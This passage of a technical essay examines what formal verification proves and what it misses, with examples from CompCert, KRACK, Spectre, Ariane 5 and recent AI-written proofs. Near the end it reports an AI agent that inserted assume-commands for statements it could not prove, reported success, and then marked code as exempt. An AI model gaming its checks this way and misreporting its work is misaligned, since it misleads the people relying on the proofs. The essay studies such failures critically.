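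So the social process has moved elsewhere. Keles argues that people trusted CompCert and seL4 partly because reviewers had examined them, other researchers had built on them, and the developers had reputations to lose. He guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of "formally verified" software by perhaps a thousand. The number of people willing to read definitions presumably hasn't grown nearly as much. Keles wants to abolish the phrase "formally verified software" and have developers state which properties they verified and what they trusted. That would be an improvement, though a reader can't tell from a list of proved properties which important ones are missing.

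De Millo and colleagues also feared that proofs would make engineers careless, which they called the Titanic effect. The designers of Euclid, a programming language intended for verification, made no special provision for handling errors because they expected verified programs to have none. This is only one example, but the concern is reasonable. Error handling can limit the damage from false assumptions about hardware or users, which a proof doesn't catch. Lipton, one of those colleagues, now has mixed feelings about the paper. In *A Polemical Overreach* (Lipton, 2019), he stands by some of its points and notes that verification of large software systems was still rare.

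### Moonrise over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, an American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The moon had risen, and its surface was reflecting the radar signals. The officers in charge doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader was in New York, and nobody launched a counter-attack.

Smith (1985), in *The Limits of Correctness*, argued that a proof of the system's correctness would not have prevented the false alarm. Programmers base both the program and its specification on a model of the world, and any model leaves things out. The designers' model of the sky left out echoes from the moon. A proof that the program meets its specification doesn't check the model against the world. Smith thought it "somewhere between misleading and immoral" to call the result correctness. He preferred "relative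 consistency", since the proof shows only that two formal descriptions are compatible.

He also showed how hard it is to write down even a simple intention. Suppose someone wants a program that factors numbers, and specifies that, given C, it must produce A and B such that A × B = C. They prove the program correct, but when they try it on 14, it returns 1 and 14 instead of 2 and 7. They add the condition that neither answer may be 1 and prove the new program correct too, but it returns −1 and −14, because each correction excludes only the bad answer someone has just seen.

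The engineers could add the moon to the model and prove that moonrise never triggers an alarm. But they would have to think of the moon first, and once they had, a test would probably reveal the problem too. The proof would still be useful, because it would add assurance that the correction works at every angle and distance in the model, but it wouldn't help with the next thing they haven't thought of.

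When a small program and its specification disagree, there is often more reason to trust the specification, although Smith says there is not. His own example of a specification for milk deliveries is a single sentence (one delivery to each store, by the shortest total route), while the program would need directions for every turn. It is much easier to check that the sentence is what the dairy wants than to check the program. Smith's claim is stronger for an operating system or a defence system, whose specification may run to volumes.

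Smith's argument also applies to simulation, because a simulator is built from a model. If the simulated sky had no moon, the Thule system would have passed every test, however many times the engineers ran the simulation. Nancy Leveson, a leading software safety researcher whom egdaylight quotes, later repeated Smith's point about verification.

### Can a theorem be about a machine?

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer made the more radical claim that using verification to guarantee a program's performance with complete reliability is "not even a theoretical possibility". He argued that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is an abstract structure, but a program running on a computer is part of a physical process, and knowledge of physical processes is always uncertain.

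Fetzer's article provoked furious letters, but also some more thoughtful replies, which the logician Jon Barwise discussed in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989). William Bevier and two colleagues accepted that a physical logic gate doesn't always behave like its mathematical counterpart. But they thought the difference was small enough to ignore, and said that denying any useful relation between the two would mean denying that physics is possible. John Dobson and Brian Randell blamed both sides, arguing that supporters had oversold verification and that Fetzer had mistaken evidence that a program will work for a claim to explain why it must.

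Barwise's answer was that verification is applied mathematics. An astronomer who calculates a satellite's orbit proves something about a model, and the result is true of the satellite as far as the model fits. Computers are a favourable case because people built them and understand them rather well. Paulson (2025) concludes in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification can completely replace testing.

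Fetzer seems to be right that no theorem can guarantee that a physical machine will work. But his pessimism doesn't follow, because the same argument applies to bridges and satellites, and engineers still do calculations for those. The practical value of a proof depends on how well its model fits the machine, which varies widely.

Barwise distinguished program correctness from computer system correctness, which is more useful than anything in Fetzer's article. Program correctness means that the program carries out the intended algorithm, while computer system correctness means that the machine does its job in the world, which requires a reliable model of its surroundings and its users. He thought that many "bugs" in released programs are failures to anticipate a situation or a use. A model of the users may need to include their beliefs about the program, their wishes and their physical abilities,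 and he considered this much harder than modelling the computer or the solar system.

In Jackson's terms, program correctness concerns only the specification (S), while computer system correctness also involves the domain assumptions (W) and the requirements (R). Engineers can write W in formal logic and have a checker confirm that R follows from W and S. This is worth doing because it forces them to list their domain assumptions, but the checker can't confirm that those assumptions hold on the actual runway.

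### What Rice's theorem rules out

Critics sometimes cite a result published by the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953 to argue that verification can't work. The result covers any property of what programs compute, as opposed to how their text is written. If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every program, whether it does.

The proof can be sketched for one property. Suppose an algorithm could always tell whether a program returns the number 7 on at least one input. For any program Q and input x, we can write a new program that ignores its own input, runs Q on x, and then returns 7. The new program returns 7 if Q eventually stops on x, and otherwise never returns anything. The algorithm could therefore be used to tell whether Q stops on x. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program and input, so the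 supposed algorithm cannot exist. With small changes, the construction works for every other property the theorem covers.

The theorem is about a single procedure that must give the right answer for every program. It's still possible to prove something about a particular program, as with the midpoint calculation above. A verifier can also return "unknown", and the engineers can then rewrite the program until the verifier can complete a proof. They choose which programs to build, so they can avoid the ones they can't prove anything about.

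More often the obstacle is computing time. An algorithm could in principle check every state of a finite-state system, but Donaldson notes that the number of states typically grows exponentially with the number of components. AI doesn't reduce that number, but he suspects that it can still find proofs because writing a proof is more like programming than like searching through every case.

### Bounding a neural network

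A neural network with fixed weights and a fixed-size input always stops, so Rice's theorem doesn't apply. Proofs are still difficult because there are so many possible inputs. Researchers often test networks by attacking them, or searching for inputs that cause mistakes. DeepMind's *Identifying and eliminating bugs in learned predictive models*, an account of research up to about 2018, reports that many models that looked robust against weak attacks had essentially no accuracy against stronger ones.

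A verifier works from the other side. It starts with a region of inputs and calculates limits that the outputs can't exceed. One simple method, interval bound propagation, carries a lower and an upper limit through each layer. Suppose a tiny network has one input x, anywhere from 0 to 1, and two internal units:

h₁ = max(0, x + 2)

h₂ = max(0, x + 1)

output = h₁ − h₂

The verifier calculates that h₁ is between 2 and 3 and h₂ is between 1 and 2, so the output is at least 2 − 2 = 0 and at most 3 − 1 = 2. This proves that the output does not exceed 2 for any of the infinitely many values of x.

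In fact the output is always 1. The limits are loose because the method treats the two units separately and allows h₁ to be at its lowest while h₂ is at its highest, which can't happen. The method would therefore fail to prove that the output is always at least 0.4, although this is true. DeepMind calls such methods sound but incomplete, meaning that anything they prove is true but they can't prove everything that is true. The usual remedy is to split the region. If x is split into the ranges 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, the limits are 0.5 and 1.5 in both, and the proof succeeds. However, a large network may need an astronomical number of splits.

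In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced Reluplex, a verifier for networks made of units like those above. Each unit is either switched on or stuck at zero, so 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations. Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only when necessary, and often it isn't. The team tested it on 45 experimental networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network had 300 units and took five numbers as input, such as the distance to the other aircraft and the two speeds. Katz and colleagues proved, for example, that within set ranges of distance and speed, the networks they checked would not advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Reluplex also found an input that violated another property.

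These were real safety properties, and no number of simulated flights could have established them. But they only describe how the network responds to the inputs it receives. If a sensor reports the wrong distance, the network may give bad advice even though every theorem still holds. Similarly, the Warsaw aircraft's logic responded as it should to readings that didn't show a landing.

Verifiers have improved a lot since then. In VNN-COMP, a yearly competition where research teams run their tools on the same problems, the tool α,β-CROWN came first every year from 2021 to 2024. It combines tighter limits with splitting and runs on graphics processors. The networks in the competition are still far smaller than large language models.

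Even a completed proof can be wrong about a network as it runs on a computer. In 2021, Kai Jia and Martin Rinard attacked image classifiers that a verifier had certified. The verification assumed exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers at almost every step. Jia and Rinard looked for images where the certified margin was close to zero, so that rounding errors could change the decision, and found altered images that the network misclassified although the verifier had ruled this out. Fetzer's opponents had considered this kind of false assumption in the model of the computer small enough to ignore. It usually is, but an attacker can search for inputs where it matters.

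### Why "does no harm" is harder than pixels

The usual theorem about an image classifier is that no small change to the pixels alters the label. Let x be an image with the label c, and let ε be the largest change allowed to any pixel. The property is:

for every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε at each pixel i, f_c(x′) > f_j(x′) for every other label j

where f_j is the network's score for label j. Everything in this statement is a number at the network's own inputs or outputs, so a verifier has all it needs.

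It is also a rather weak requirement, since a network that labels every picture "cat" satisfies it. The theorem doesn't show that c was the right label, and it covers only images within ε of the ones the engineers chose. Those images may not include the same object in fog or seen from behind.

"The system does no harm" is a different kind of property, because harm happens to people after the output has left the system. To state it formally, someone would need to define harm precisely enough for a proof checker and describe how each output affects the world. The same chatbot answer about medicine doses could save one reader and kill another, depending on facts about the readers that never reach the model. Engineers can prove substitute properties, such as that a program never sends a file outside a certain network. The value of a substitute depends on someone's judgement that it captures the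 harm, and the proof does not cover that judgement. DeepMind listed the same difficulty among its open problems and suggested that systems might learn specifications from people's feedback. But a learned specification could contain the kind of mistake that the proof was supposed to exclude.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers nevertheless want to prove safety in the world. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in *Provably safe systems* (2023) that this is the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. AI would find the proofs, and people would need to trust only a simple checker. Hardware could refuse to run any program that arrived without a proof that it met the rules. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues set out three components that such a guarantee needs:

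- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects
- a verifier, which produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model

The guarantee need not be absolute. It can be an upper limit on the probability of harm.

This is in effect a plan to formalise the whole of Jackson's scheme. The world model is W, and the safety specification corresponds to R because it is about effects in the world. Ordinary verification only checks the program against S. If the plan worked, it would expose many design mistakes that a proof about the code alone would miss. A proof for the Warsaw aircraft would have had to include the wings' lift and the wet runway, and the engineers might have found that in some landings the locks stay on for nine seconds. But the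 result would still have depended on which landings they modelled.

Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to symbols, and that the best anyone can hope for is a guarantee about a rough approximation of the world. The threats people worry about most, such as an engineered virus, involve living bodies and societies that nobody can model in enough detail. Even with a perfect model, nobody could measure the starting conditions accurately enough. He doubted that AI would help solve these problems in time. He also noted that a proof about a machine's design doesn't show that the machine an inspector examines matches that design.

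One of the supporters' replies is that a model need not be exact, because it can use ranges and probabilities wide enough to include what nobody knows. Engineers do this when they design a bridge for more than the expected load. The method works if the true behaviour lies within the range. Long experience with bridges suggests how wide that range should be, but nobody has such experience with a society that has a new kind of AI in it. A range wide enough to be safe might also include so many disasters that no useful system could pass.

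A better reply is that engineers can choose to prove properties that don't require the difficult modelling. They don't have to model the human body to prove that a DNA synthesis machine refuses every sequence missing from an approved list. This is a sensible design, and the theorem would be about software and a fairly simple machine. However, someone has to decide which sequences go on the list, and the proof would not catch a mistake in that decision. Dickson's point about inspection also still applies, because someone could modify the machine.

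Supporters also expected AI to make proofs easy to produce, and Donaldson's and Keles's accounts show that they were right and Dickson was too pessimistic. Chip designers had long proved small circuits correct while relying on simulation for whole processors, and easier proofs could let them prove much larger designs correct. Once a proof exists, any customer can check it without trusting the manufacturer, and engineers can build on it in later proofs. None of this makes it easier to model a virus or measure the state of the world, so the part of Dickson's case that rests on those two problems is still strong.

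The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on these ideas through its Safeguarded AI programme. Its May 2026 call for proposals was about cybersecurity. According to Donaldson, whose project won funding under the call, teams must use AI to build security-critical software components that are ready for real use and have machine-checked proofs of their main properties. The call is based on the premise that "speed from AI does not require trust in AI". Cybersecurity is a good choice of subject because much of the world model describes a computer, which is the favourable case Barwise identified. However, proofs about these components fall far short of guaranteeing what an advanced AI system does to society.

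Donaldson's project, Keystone, aims to verify the software that runs large language models for many users at once. Such software has an unusually precise specification, because the next piece of text is a mathematical function of the model's weights and the text so far. The team wants to prove that a fast implementation, which takes shortcuts to save time and memory, still computes that function. If they succeed, users will have good reason to believe that the server runs the model faithfully. But the weights are part of the specification, so if the model learned a bad rule in training, a server that meets the specification will reproduce that rule exactly.

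## Errors found in software that had been proved correct

A proof of correctness relies on a trusted base, which is everything it assumes without proving: the specification, the models of the hardware and surroundings, the proof checker and any unverified code. Any of these can contain errors. Since 2011, several research teams have searched verified software for mistakes and recorded where they found them. Their records give some idea of how often each part fails in practice.

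### Compilers

In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, which describes three years of testing with Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs. Each program has only one correct output under the C standard. The team compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler probably had a bug, so the team didn't have to work out the correct output beforehand.

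"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" (2011) describes Csmith, a tool that tests compilers with randomly generated C programs. Csmith's developers reported more than 325 bugs to 11 compiler teams, including the team behind CompCert, who had proved that the code their compiler generates behaves like the source program. Csmith found errors in early versions of CompCert, but only in parts without a proof. By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no case of wrong code, after about six years of processor time. All the other compilers had errors in their middle stages, which rearrange a program to make it faster. CompCert has proofs for those stages, and Csmith found no errors in them.

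Monniaux and Boulmé (2022), in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*, examined what had gone wrong since then in CompCert and two offshoots. None of the problems were in the verified parts. Two were in the front end, which interprets the source text. In one, CompCert measured the wrong one of two variables with the same name and reserved three bytes instead of four. Most of the others were in the last step, which expands the compiler's internal instructions and prints them as text for another program to turn into machine code. For example, CompCert printed the arguments of a rare multiply-and-add instruction in the wrong order. On four types of processor, a faulty check in the code for copying blocks of memory made CompCert produce wrong programs without warning.

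These are ordinary programming mistakes, and Monniaux and Boulmé think that systematic testing would deal with them. They also describe a subtler kind of mistake, in which some specifications listed too few of the registers (a processor's own storage slots) that an instruction overwrites. This did no harm, because CompCert never kept anything important in the missing registers. But if someone had added a common optimisation on two of those processors, CompCert could have generated wrong code while every proof still succeeded.

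CompCert relies on the proof checker Coq, since renamed Rocq, in which people have found about one critical bug a year. One of these bugs let users prove "false", and therefore anything, by defining a type with more than 255 constructors. Such a bug could hide an error in the compiler only if someone triggered it by accident and neither inspection nor testing caught it. Monniaux and Boulmé consider this very unlikely, and nothing in CompCert's history contradicts them.

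Combining two proofs can leave a further assumption unproved. Gernot Heiser, who led the design of the verified seL4 kernel, argued against compiling seL4 with CompCert because the two projects use different logics. Nobody could be certain that both projects made the same assumptions about what a C program means.

### Distributed systems

In 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues at the University of Washington published a study of three verified distributed systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Distributed systems run on several computers and must stay consistent when messages arrive late or a machine crashes. The team read and tested the code and found 16 bugs, none of them in the proved protocols. Eleven were in the unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the operating system, three were in specifications and two were in the verification tools.

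Some of the errors had serious consequences. Servers crashed or returned wrong results, and in one system a mistake in encoding requests let a client insert extra commands. One specification didn't require the system to carry out a repeated request only once, so a program could have met it while charging a customer twice after a lost reply. One of the tool bugs could make a verifier accept incorrect programs.

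### Amazon's specifications

Amazon Web Services has verified aws-c-common, a library of basic data structures that many of its other programs use. Its engineers wrote 169 small proofs in C, each covering one function. The tool CBMC turns each function and its conditions into a logical formula, then searches for an input, up to a size limit, that satisfies the precondition but breaks the postcondition. If CBMC finds none, the function passes.

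Priya, Zhou and colleagues spent a year moving all 169 proofs to a second tool, SeaHorn, and found six errors in the specifications and supporting code (*Verifying Verified Code*, 2021). According to GitHub's records, at least three of these errors had been there for two years or more.

One proof covered a function that multiplies two numbers and reports an error if the result is too large for 64 bits. The postcondition tested whether the *sum* was too large. If both numbers are ten billion, the product doesn't fit but the sum does, so the check was wrong. It passed because Amazon's engineers had restricted the first number to zero or the largest possible value to save computing time, and the wrong check holds for those two values. SeaHorn was fast enough to run without the restriction and immediately produced a counterexample.

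Amazon's repair arguably introduced another mistake. The new postcondition calls CBMC's overflow test, but CBMC also replaces the multiplication function with a call to that test when it analyses the library. The proof therefore compares the test with itself and covers none of the code that customers run.

Another error was in the definition of a valid byte buffer, which many of the proofs share. It checked the length of the data where it should have checked the size of the memory set aside for it. The team discovered this indirectly. They had first assumed that a program asking for memory always gets it, and noticed that some postconditions were then unreachable. When they allowed requests for memory to fail, one of the proofs failed too. Their report led Amazon to review all its CBMC proofs, and the review turned up numerous similar problems. (CompCert's model of memory also assumes that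 such requests never fail, although Monniaux and Boulmé know of no case where this has led to wrong code.)

Priya and colleagues found only one error in the library's own code. A function that checks whether a block of memory contains only zeros broke a rule of C and could return the wrong answer. CBMC had never analysed it, because a special version replaced it during verification. The researchers don't know whether the error affects the library in use.

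### Whether auditors found errors only where they looked

In all these audits, nearly all the errors were in the trusted base rather than the proved code. This is partly true by definition. If a proof is valid and the checker is sound, the proved code can't depart from its specification under the stated assumptions, so any error must be somewhere else. The scarcity of errors in proved code is therefore mainly evidence that proof checkers work. It doesn't show how many errors remain in total, and the number found depends on how hard people searched.

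Where the auditors chose to look also affects the pattern. Monniaux and Boulmé set out to survey CompCert's trusted base, and Fonseca's team built a testing toolkit that concentrates on the parts where proved and unproved code meet. These choices were reasonable, but they make the eleven, three and two in Fonseca's count a poor guide to the relative risk in those places. Specification errors are probably undercounted, because a missing requirement, unlike a crashed server, is visible only to someone who compares the specification with what people want.

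Other evidence is less open to this objection. Csmith's random programs pass through the whole compiler, and they exposed errors in the middle stages of every compiler except CompCert. Priya and colleagues ran a different tool over the verified functions as well as the specifications. *Keel* (2026) reports a similar comparison, in which researchers tested their own verified checker, which decides whether small programs are safe to load into the Linux kernel, alongside an ordinary checker from a project called BCF. They fed about 64 million altered certificates to both. The verified checker never crashed, hung or leaked memory, while the same inputs exposed five bugs in BCF's checker, two of which no other method had revealed.

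The pattern seems real, although the auditors' choices probably exaggerate it. Proof removes kinds of error that heavy testing leaves behind in comparable software, and the errors that remain are mostly in specifications, models and connecting code. Monniaux and Boulmé say that CompCert's releases have had many orders of magnitude fewer known bugs than the usual compilers. That comparison probably overstates what proof achieved, since the usual compilers are much larger and have many more users to report bugs. The audited projects were also few, prestigious and built by specialists, so the findings may not apply to proofs that AI produces in bulk.

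### Attacks on what the models left out

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven announced KRACK, an attack on WPA2, the standard that then protected nearly all encrypted Wi-Fi. When a phone joins a network, it and the access point exchange four messages to agree on a key. In 2005 Stanford researchers had proved that this exchange keeps the key secret and that each side can be sure of the other's identity. Their proof covered the protocol rather than any particular program.

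After the third message, the phone installs the key and sets its packet counter to the starting value. Messages sometimes get lost, so if the access point receives no reply, it sends the third message again. An attacker can trigger this by blocking the reply. The phone then installs the key again and resets the counter, so it encrypts new packets with numbers it has already used.

WPA2 usually encrypts a packet by combining its contents with a stream of random-looking bits that depends only on the key, the packet number and the sender's address. If two packets with contents p₁ and p₂ share the stream k, an eavesdropper can combine the two encrypted packets:

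(p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂

The symbol ⊕ means that the result has a 1 wherever exactly one of the inputs does. The stream cancels out, so an attacker who can guess the first packet can work out the second.

The attack did not contradict the 2005 theorem, because the attacker never learns the key. The proof's model ended once the two sides had agreed on a key, and did not cover when a device should install it. People wanted strangers to be unable to read their traffic. A secret key ensures this only if no device uses a packet number twice with the same key, a domain assumption that nobody had checked. Linux and some Android devices were even more vulnerable. They followed the sensible practice of wiping the key from memory after installing it, so the second time they installed a key made entirely of zeros.

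Spectre and Meltdown, which researchers disclosed in January 2018, are attacks that exploit the timing of processors. Suppose a program contains these lines:

```
if (x < size)
    y = table[data[x] * 4096]
```

The program reads `data` only at positions below `size`, and an engineer could prove that it never reads beyond the end. But a modern processor may have to wait for memory before it can compare `x` with `size`, so it predicts the result and carries on. If an attacker supplies an `x` that is too large and the prediction is wrong, the processor reads a secret byte beyond the end of `data` and uses it to choose a position in `table`. The processor discards the results when it detects the mistake, but by then it has copied that part of `table` into its cache, a small store of recently used data. The attacker then times a read from each of the 256 possible positions. The fastest read shows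 which position the processor used, and therefore the value of the secret byte.

In the Meltdown attack, the processor lets an ordinary program briefly use the operating system's data before enforcing the ban on reading it. In both Meltdown and the related Spectre attack, the processor follows its instruction manual, which describes the results of instructions but not how long they take. Most formal models of processors also leave out timing.

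Engineers knew about this omission, which is on seL4's list of assumptions, but few people had realised how much a program could leak through timing. Reviewers can use a written assumption to decide where to look, but not to judge how much damage to expect if it is false. The usual repairs can also be hard to model. Amazon's library uses pieces of assembly code to prevent timing attacks, and when Priya and colleagues used a third tool, KLEE, they had to leave out the proofs involving that code because KLEE couldn't process assembly.

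### Proofs for 239 test programs

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Anthropic's model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that fuzzes such libraries, meaning it runs them on huge numbers of random inputs. People had already written small test programs, called harnesses, for each library. A harness passes an input to some of the library's functions and sometimes checks the result.

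According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), Claude proved for 239 fuzz-test harnesses that the program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed check, on every input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so fuzzing could not establish this. The work took a few weeks.

The theorems are about a model in which RISC-V machine code runs on Linux as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory. Most computers that use these libraries have other processors, and so run different machine code. The theorems are still good evidence about the libraries on those computers, because many memory errors are in the source code and would appear on any processor. They are not evidence about errors that arise when several threads run at once.

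*Pre-QED* (2026) explains that nobody wrote a separate specification for this project, because the harness defines correct behaviour. This saves much work and means that one AI model didn't write both the program's specification and its proof. But the specification is only as good as the harness. For example, a harness might compress a file, decompress it and check that the original comes back. Claude's proof would establish that this check always passes, but it would also pass for a "compressor" that copied its input unchanged. *Pre-QED* also suggests that fuzzing harnesses may not suit verification. That seems plausible, because people wrote them to provoke crashes, and a real application may call the same functions in a different order or use functions that the harness never calls.

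The search for proofs exposed many errors in the code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) mentions bugs that had gone undetected for years in libraries that OSS-Fuzz had been testing. *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), from the Russian news site OpenNET, puts the number in the hundreds, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. It also reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression software zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the published standard for its format. This is a stronger kind of result because people wrote the standard independently of the code.

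*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small teaching operating system with 6,657 lines of C and assembly code. The proof takes about 1.6 million lines. During the work, the researchers found 11 bugs in xv6, as well as one in the formal model of the RISC-V processor and one in the software that translates that model for the proof assistant Lean. An error in the processor model could have undermined the theorem, so it is encouraging that the proof attempt exposed it. In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) explain that formalising a program finds bugs because it forces people and AI models to reason explicitly about their assumptions. They work for a company that sells verification, but the xv6 counts support their claim.

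Audits of finished systems leave out bugs found during verification, such as the 11 in xv6, so they make proof look less useful than it is.

### How a proof becomes vacuous

Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, show how a proof can be vacuous, or too weak to rule out wrong programs, with the example of a program that should return the largest number in a list. In simplified notation, the faulty version looks like this:

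```
MaxCorrect(nums, r) means   r >= 0

Max(nums) returns r
ensures   MaxCorrect(nums, r)
r = 0
```

Given the list 5, 3, 7, the program returns 0. The verifier accepts this program because `MaxCorrect` requires only that the result isn't negative. A better definition would require that `r` is in the list and that no number in the list exceeds it. Both conditions are necessary, because the program could return 3 with only the first and a billion with only the second.

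An AI model can also write the better definition and then leave it out of the postcondition. The verifier again reports success, because the postcondition contains no requirement about the maximum.

Vempaty and colleagues rebuilt a published system in which an AI model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, and the system then translates them into Python. Using Claude Opus 4.7, they generated 1,640 programs for HumanEval's short programming problems. The verifier accepted 99.1% of them. Of the accepted programs, 94.7% had no postcondition (a statement of what must be true when the program finishes), 3.4% had one that didn't mention a separately defined specification, and 1.9% had one that did. On two harder sets of problems, the share with a postcondition that mentioned such a specification was 2.7% and 2.3%.

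The proofs in that 98% still had value, because the verifier had shown that the programs terminate and don't, for example, read past the end of a list. A postcondition written directly into the program can also be meaningful without mentioning a separate definition, though one that mentions a definition can be trivial. But even if every postcondition was meaningful, only 5.3% of the accepted programs had a proof about what they were supposed to compute.

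Most of the programs were still correct, and 92.6% of all the programs generated passed HumanEval's basic tests. Vempaty and colleagues blame the way people report results, not the system they rebuilt. The system's prompt included an example without a postcondition, and Dafny checks that example's expected answers only when the program runs. The model copied this pattern. The researchers used only one model and didn't separate the prompt's effect from other causes, so the figures may not apply to systems that ask for postconditions.

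Vempaty and colleagues' own system rejects any component whose postcondition doesn't refer to the specification. They used it to produce Rust programs. On one set of problems, 124 of 1,080 fully verified programs (11.48%) failed hidden tests, and on another, 229 of 1,545 (14.82%) did. Weak specifications are an obvious possible cause, but Vempaty and colleagues point out that a failure could also come from a faulty translation from Dafny to Rust, a mistake in the tests, or a program running out of time or memory. They didn't sort the failures by cause.

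They also tested the specifications more directly. They took 1,316 verified programs that had passed the hidden tests and used a procedure called Post2Exe, which turns a postcondition into a small program and checks whether it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Only 535 programs (40.7%) passed this check and the accompanying ones, including one on the preconditions. In many of the rest, the code was probably fine, but the specification would have accepted a worse program.

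Post2Exe catches a postcondition that is too weak, but only if someone supplies a wrong answer that the postcondition should reject. Unreachable assertions need a different check. One of Amazon's proofs, in simplified form, tested an assertion only when `a` was both less than `b - 5` and at least `b + 5`, because somebody had written "and" instead of "or". No ordinary numbers satisfy both conditions, so the assertion could never fail. SeaHorn's vacuity detector, which looks for assertions no execution can reach, found this one. CBMC's coverage report had also marked the line as never executed, but apparently nobody had noticed, since lines can stay unexecuted for harmless reasons. The detector gives false alarms when the compiler duplicates an assertion, and it can miss an unreachable assertion if the compiler deletes it first. Priya and colleagues say they don't know what errors remain.

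### FrodoKEM and a transposed key

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a larger experiment with AI-written security software. Philipp, who works at the German security company secunet, supervised AI agents that wrote nearly all of about 77,700 lines of code in SPARK, a version of the language Ada designed for verification. SPARK's prover accepted all 49,280 statements it had to check.

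One component was FrodoKEM, an encryption method designed to withstand quantum computers. Its encoder is supposed to pack two bits of the message into each number for the smallest size of FrodoKEM, and three or four for the larger sizes. The agent wrote an encoder that always packed two. Every proof succeeded, and the smallest size also passed its tests. The error showed up only when Philipp's system ran the larger sizes against the official test cases, which list inputs with their correct outputs.

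Philipp presents this as a correct proof of a wrong specification. More exactly, the specification omitted the relevant requirement. For FrodoKEM, the agents had proved only that the code has no run-time errors, such as overflows or reads outside a block of memory, and an encoder can pack the wrong number of bits without causing any. A reviewer checking the specification for false statements would have found none, and would have had to notice the omission instead.

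The other case involved SSH, a protocol for secure connections between computers. Each side calculates its encryption keys by joining four items and applying a hash function, which scrambles them into a fixed-length number. The standard gives the order, and the agent swapped the two items in the middle:

```
standard:   HASH(K || H || X || session_id)
agent:      HASH(K || X || H || session_id)
```

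Again every proof went through. The opening exchange with OpenSSH, a widely used independent program, also seemed to work because it doesn't depend on these keys, but the first encrypted packet came out as nonsense. If the agent's program had been at both ends of the connection, both ends would have calculated the same wrong keys and the connection would have worked. Only a comparison with something the agent hadn't written, such as OpenSSH or FrodoKEM's official test cases, could reveal this kind of mistake.

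AI-written proofs also bring a problem that the earlier audits didn't encounter. The checker rejects invalid steps, as Kleppmann points out, but an agent can avoid proving something at all. When one of Philipp's agents couldn't prove some statements about another encryption method, ML-KEM, it inserted commands telling the prover to assume them, then reported success. Philipp noticed and forbade this. Later the agent began to mark pieces of code as exempt from proof. He couldn't ban that too, because some code, such as the part that handles network connections, has to be exempt. He relies on written instructions and human review instead, so readers need to check a proof's list of assumptions and exemptions, as well as the prover's result, to know what it covers.

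## Accidents in which software did what it was specified to do

Auditors can easily overlook a missing requirement, but after a serious accident people have to compare the specification with what they wanted. Investigators get the design documents, the test records and the engineers' explanations, and they know roughly which assumption to look for because it has just failed. The Warsaw landing led to this kind of comparison. The official reports on two lost spacecraft and two airliner crashes give more detail than the Warsaw report about what engineers had tested beforehand and why the tests missed the mistake.

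### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5, a new European rocket, swerved off its path about 37 seconds after its main engine began to ignite, then broke up and exploded. The mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions chaired the board that investigated, and *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) gives its findings.

The rocket steered using data from an inertial reference system, a unit with its own sensors and computer that works out which way the rocket is pointing and how fast it is moving. It carried two identical units, one active and one on standby. Both ran software that engineers had taken almost unchanged from the previous rocket, Ariane 4.

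Part of this software aligned the sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off. It calculated a number called the horizontal bias, which depends on the horizontal velocity that the sensors detect, and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4 the bias stayed safely below the limit during those 40 seconds, but Ariane 5 builds up horizontal velocity five times as fast. The bias grew too large, the conversion caused an error, and the standby unit shut down. The active unit did the same about 0.05 seconds later. It sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which read it as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

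The requirement (R) was that the rocket should have correct attitude data throughout the flight. The specification (S) was that each unit should keep aligning for 50 seconds after entering flight mode, and should report any error and stop its processor. Two domain assumptions (W) were false: that the horizontal bias would stay within range, and that an error in one unit would come from a random hardware fault, which would leave the standby healthy. Lions considers the decision to stop the processor the fatal one, and traces it to the Ariane programme's habit of planning only for random hardware failures.

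The calculation that overflowed had no use in flight. More than ten years earlier, engineers had let the alignment software run on after lift-off so that an Ariane 4 countdown halted at the last second could resume without 45 minutes or more of realignment. Launch teams used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the engineers kept it, presumably because they thought it unwise to change software that worked. That is usually good advice, but here it kept the specification the same after the conditions it described had changed.

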